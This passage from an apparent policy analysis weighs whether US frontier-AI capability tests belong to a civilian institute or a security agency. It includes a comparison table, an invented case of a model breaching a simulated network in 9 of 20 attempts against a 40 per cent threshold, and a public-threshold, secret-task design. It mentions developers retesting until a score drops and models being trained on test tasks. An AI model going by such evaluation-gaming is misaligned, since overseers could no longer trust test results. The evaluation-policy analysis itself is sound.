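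Security agencies can also publish for outsiders. The NSA put its name to the October guidance on AI incidents, and Britain's NCSC regularly issues advice. But these are examples of general advice, not the results of classified tests, so they don't show that a security agency would tell outsiders when a particular American model is dangerous.

The evidence that security money crowds out other safety work is weaker, and suggestive at best. Britain's newest funding favours security, yet UK AISI has continued to study persuasion and alignment. In the US, CAISI has so little money that almost any new task must displace another. But its range of subjects narrowed in 2025 because a minister changed its instructions, a year before the NSA gained its new powers. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on how models manipulate their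 outputs, but there is no sign that a security programme had taken the money for that work.

Placing the institute in a civilian agency does not guarantee wide coverage either. H.R. 9363 names only risks to national and economic security. Cantwell's framework is broader and includes human oversight of AI in employment, health care and credit, and a way for people to challenge decisions. Supporters who want a civilian institute because it will examine discrimination would need to write that into its mandate.

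Placing a testing centre in a civilian department does not guarantee its independence either. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. The centre had reportedly stopped publishing on Cairncross's instruction. A White House official said the move would fix coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

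### An invented example: a close result two weeks before release

In this invented case, a model requires extra precautions if it takes over a simulated, well-defended company network in at least 40 per cent of attempts. Two weeks before release, a model succeeds in 9 of 20, or 45 per cent.

With only 20 attempts, the result could easily be luck. If the attempts are independent, a model whose true success rate is 35 per cent would score 9 or more about one time in four. Testers would need roughly 400 attempts before a score of 45 per cent became good evidence of a true rate above 40 per cent. At the $85 that a full-length attempt cost UK AISI with Claude, 400 attempts would cost about $34,000. That is cheap compared with delaying a release or missing a danger, but somebody has to be able to ask for that many attempts.

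The table assumes that the civilian institute publishes as UK AISI does and that the security agency works under rules like those of Executive Order 14409. In the divided arrangement, the institute publishes the method and threshold, while the agency writes secret tasks and decides. The last row follows the Federation's plan.

| Arrangement | Who knows | Who can challenge the result | What the public hears | What a foreign institute can use |
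|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian institute | The institute, the developer and probably ministers | The developer, by repeating the test; researchers, once the report is out | The score and general method, perhaps only after release | The method, threshold and score |
| Security agency | The agency, senior officials and the developer's cleared staff | The developer, in private and without seeing the tasks | Nothing, unless the developer announces a review | Nothing, except perhaps a secret warning to a close ally |
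| Divided work | Both bodies and the developer | The institute, if its cleared staff can see the tasks; the developer, by running its own version | The method and threshold, and the outcome if the agency agrees | Enough to build a similar test |
| Independent assessor | The assessor, the deciding agency and the developer's cleared staff | The assessor, by telling officials that 20 attempts are too few | Whatever the agency releases | Little, while the threshold is classified |

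The civilian institute gives outsiders the most information, but without legal powers it could only advise the developer to wait. The security agency could act on information nobody else has, such as evidence that a hostile group is already using the same method of attack. But outsiders could not correct a mistake in the agency's test.

An assessor improves the decision even if the public is told nothing, but it can share little with a foreign institute unless the government also changes its disclosure rules. In all four arrangements, the developer would want to repeat the test until the score falls below 40 per cent, so the rule on retesting should be set before the first attempt. Gottheimer's bill would let the NSA extend its review, which would allow time for 400 attempts but delay the release.

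### A public threshold with secret tasks

A government could publish a cyber threshold but keep parts of the test secret, much as schools publish a syllabus but keep this year's exam questions secret. It would publish a written description of the ability level, the number of attempts, the tools a model may use, the strength of the defences, the scoring and the rule for close results. It would keep the layout of the test network and its software flaws secret.

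Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* accepts that officials may need to classify some details, but criticises the plan for lacking public criteria, an unclassified summary of outcomes and outside review. H.R. 9363 comes fairly close to a two-part standard by combining a published definition of covered systems with the option of classified tests, but it does not require a published pass mark.

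In the invented example, the developer could have built its own network from the public description and discovered months earlier that its model was near the limit. Legislators could argue about whether 40 per cent was too high. Japan's institute could adopt the same threshold without learning any American secrets, and nobody could train a model on the hidden tasks.

Two networks built from the same description will still differ in difficulty, so a score of 40 per cent on the American one might correspond to 60 per cent on the Japanese one. The two institutes could run the same group of released models on both networks and use the scores to put the tests on a common scale. They could calculate that scale with the item response method that CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

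Outsiders also could not tell whether the secret tasks matched the agency's description of them. An agency might announce a test of attacks on company networks but fill it with attacks its own operators find useful. Outside assessors with security clearances could compare the tasks with the description, and the government could publish old tasks once software makers had fixed the flaws those tasks relied on. Publication would come too late to correct a decision about that year's models, but it would show whether the agency had been honest.

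The approach works better for hacking than for biology. The public half of a biological standard would have to be vaguer, because a precise description of the step in making a pathogen at which a model's help becomes dangerous might help criminals decide where to concentrate their efforts.

Publishing a threshold would not oblige anyone to publish which models had crossed it or to report software flaws found during testing. To protect the software's users, a separate rule would have to require whichever body ran the test to report the flaws to the software's maker within a fixed number of days.
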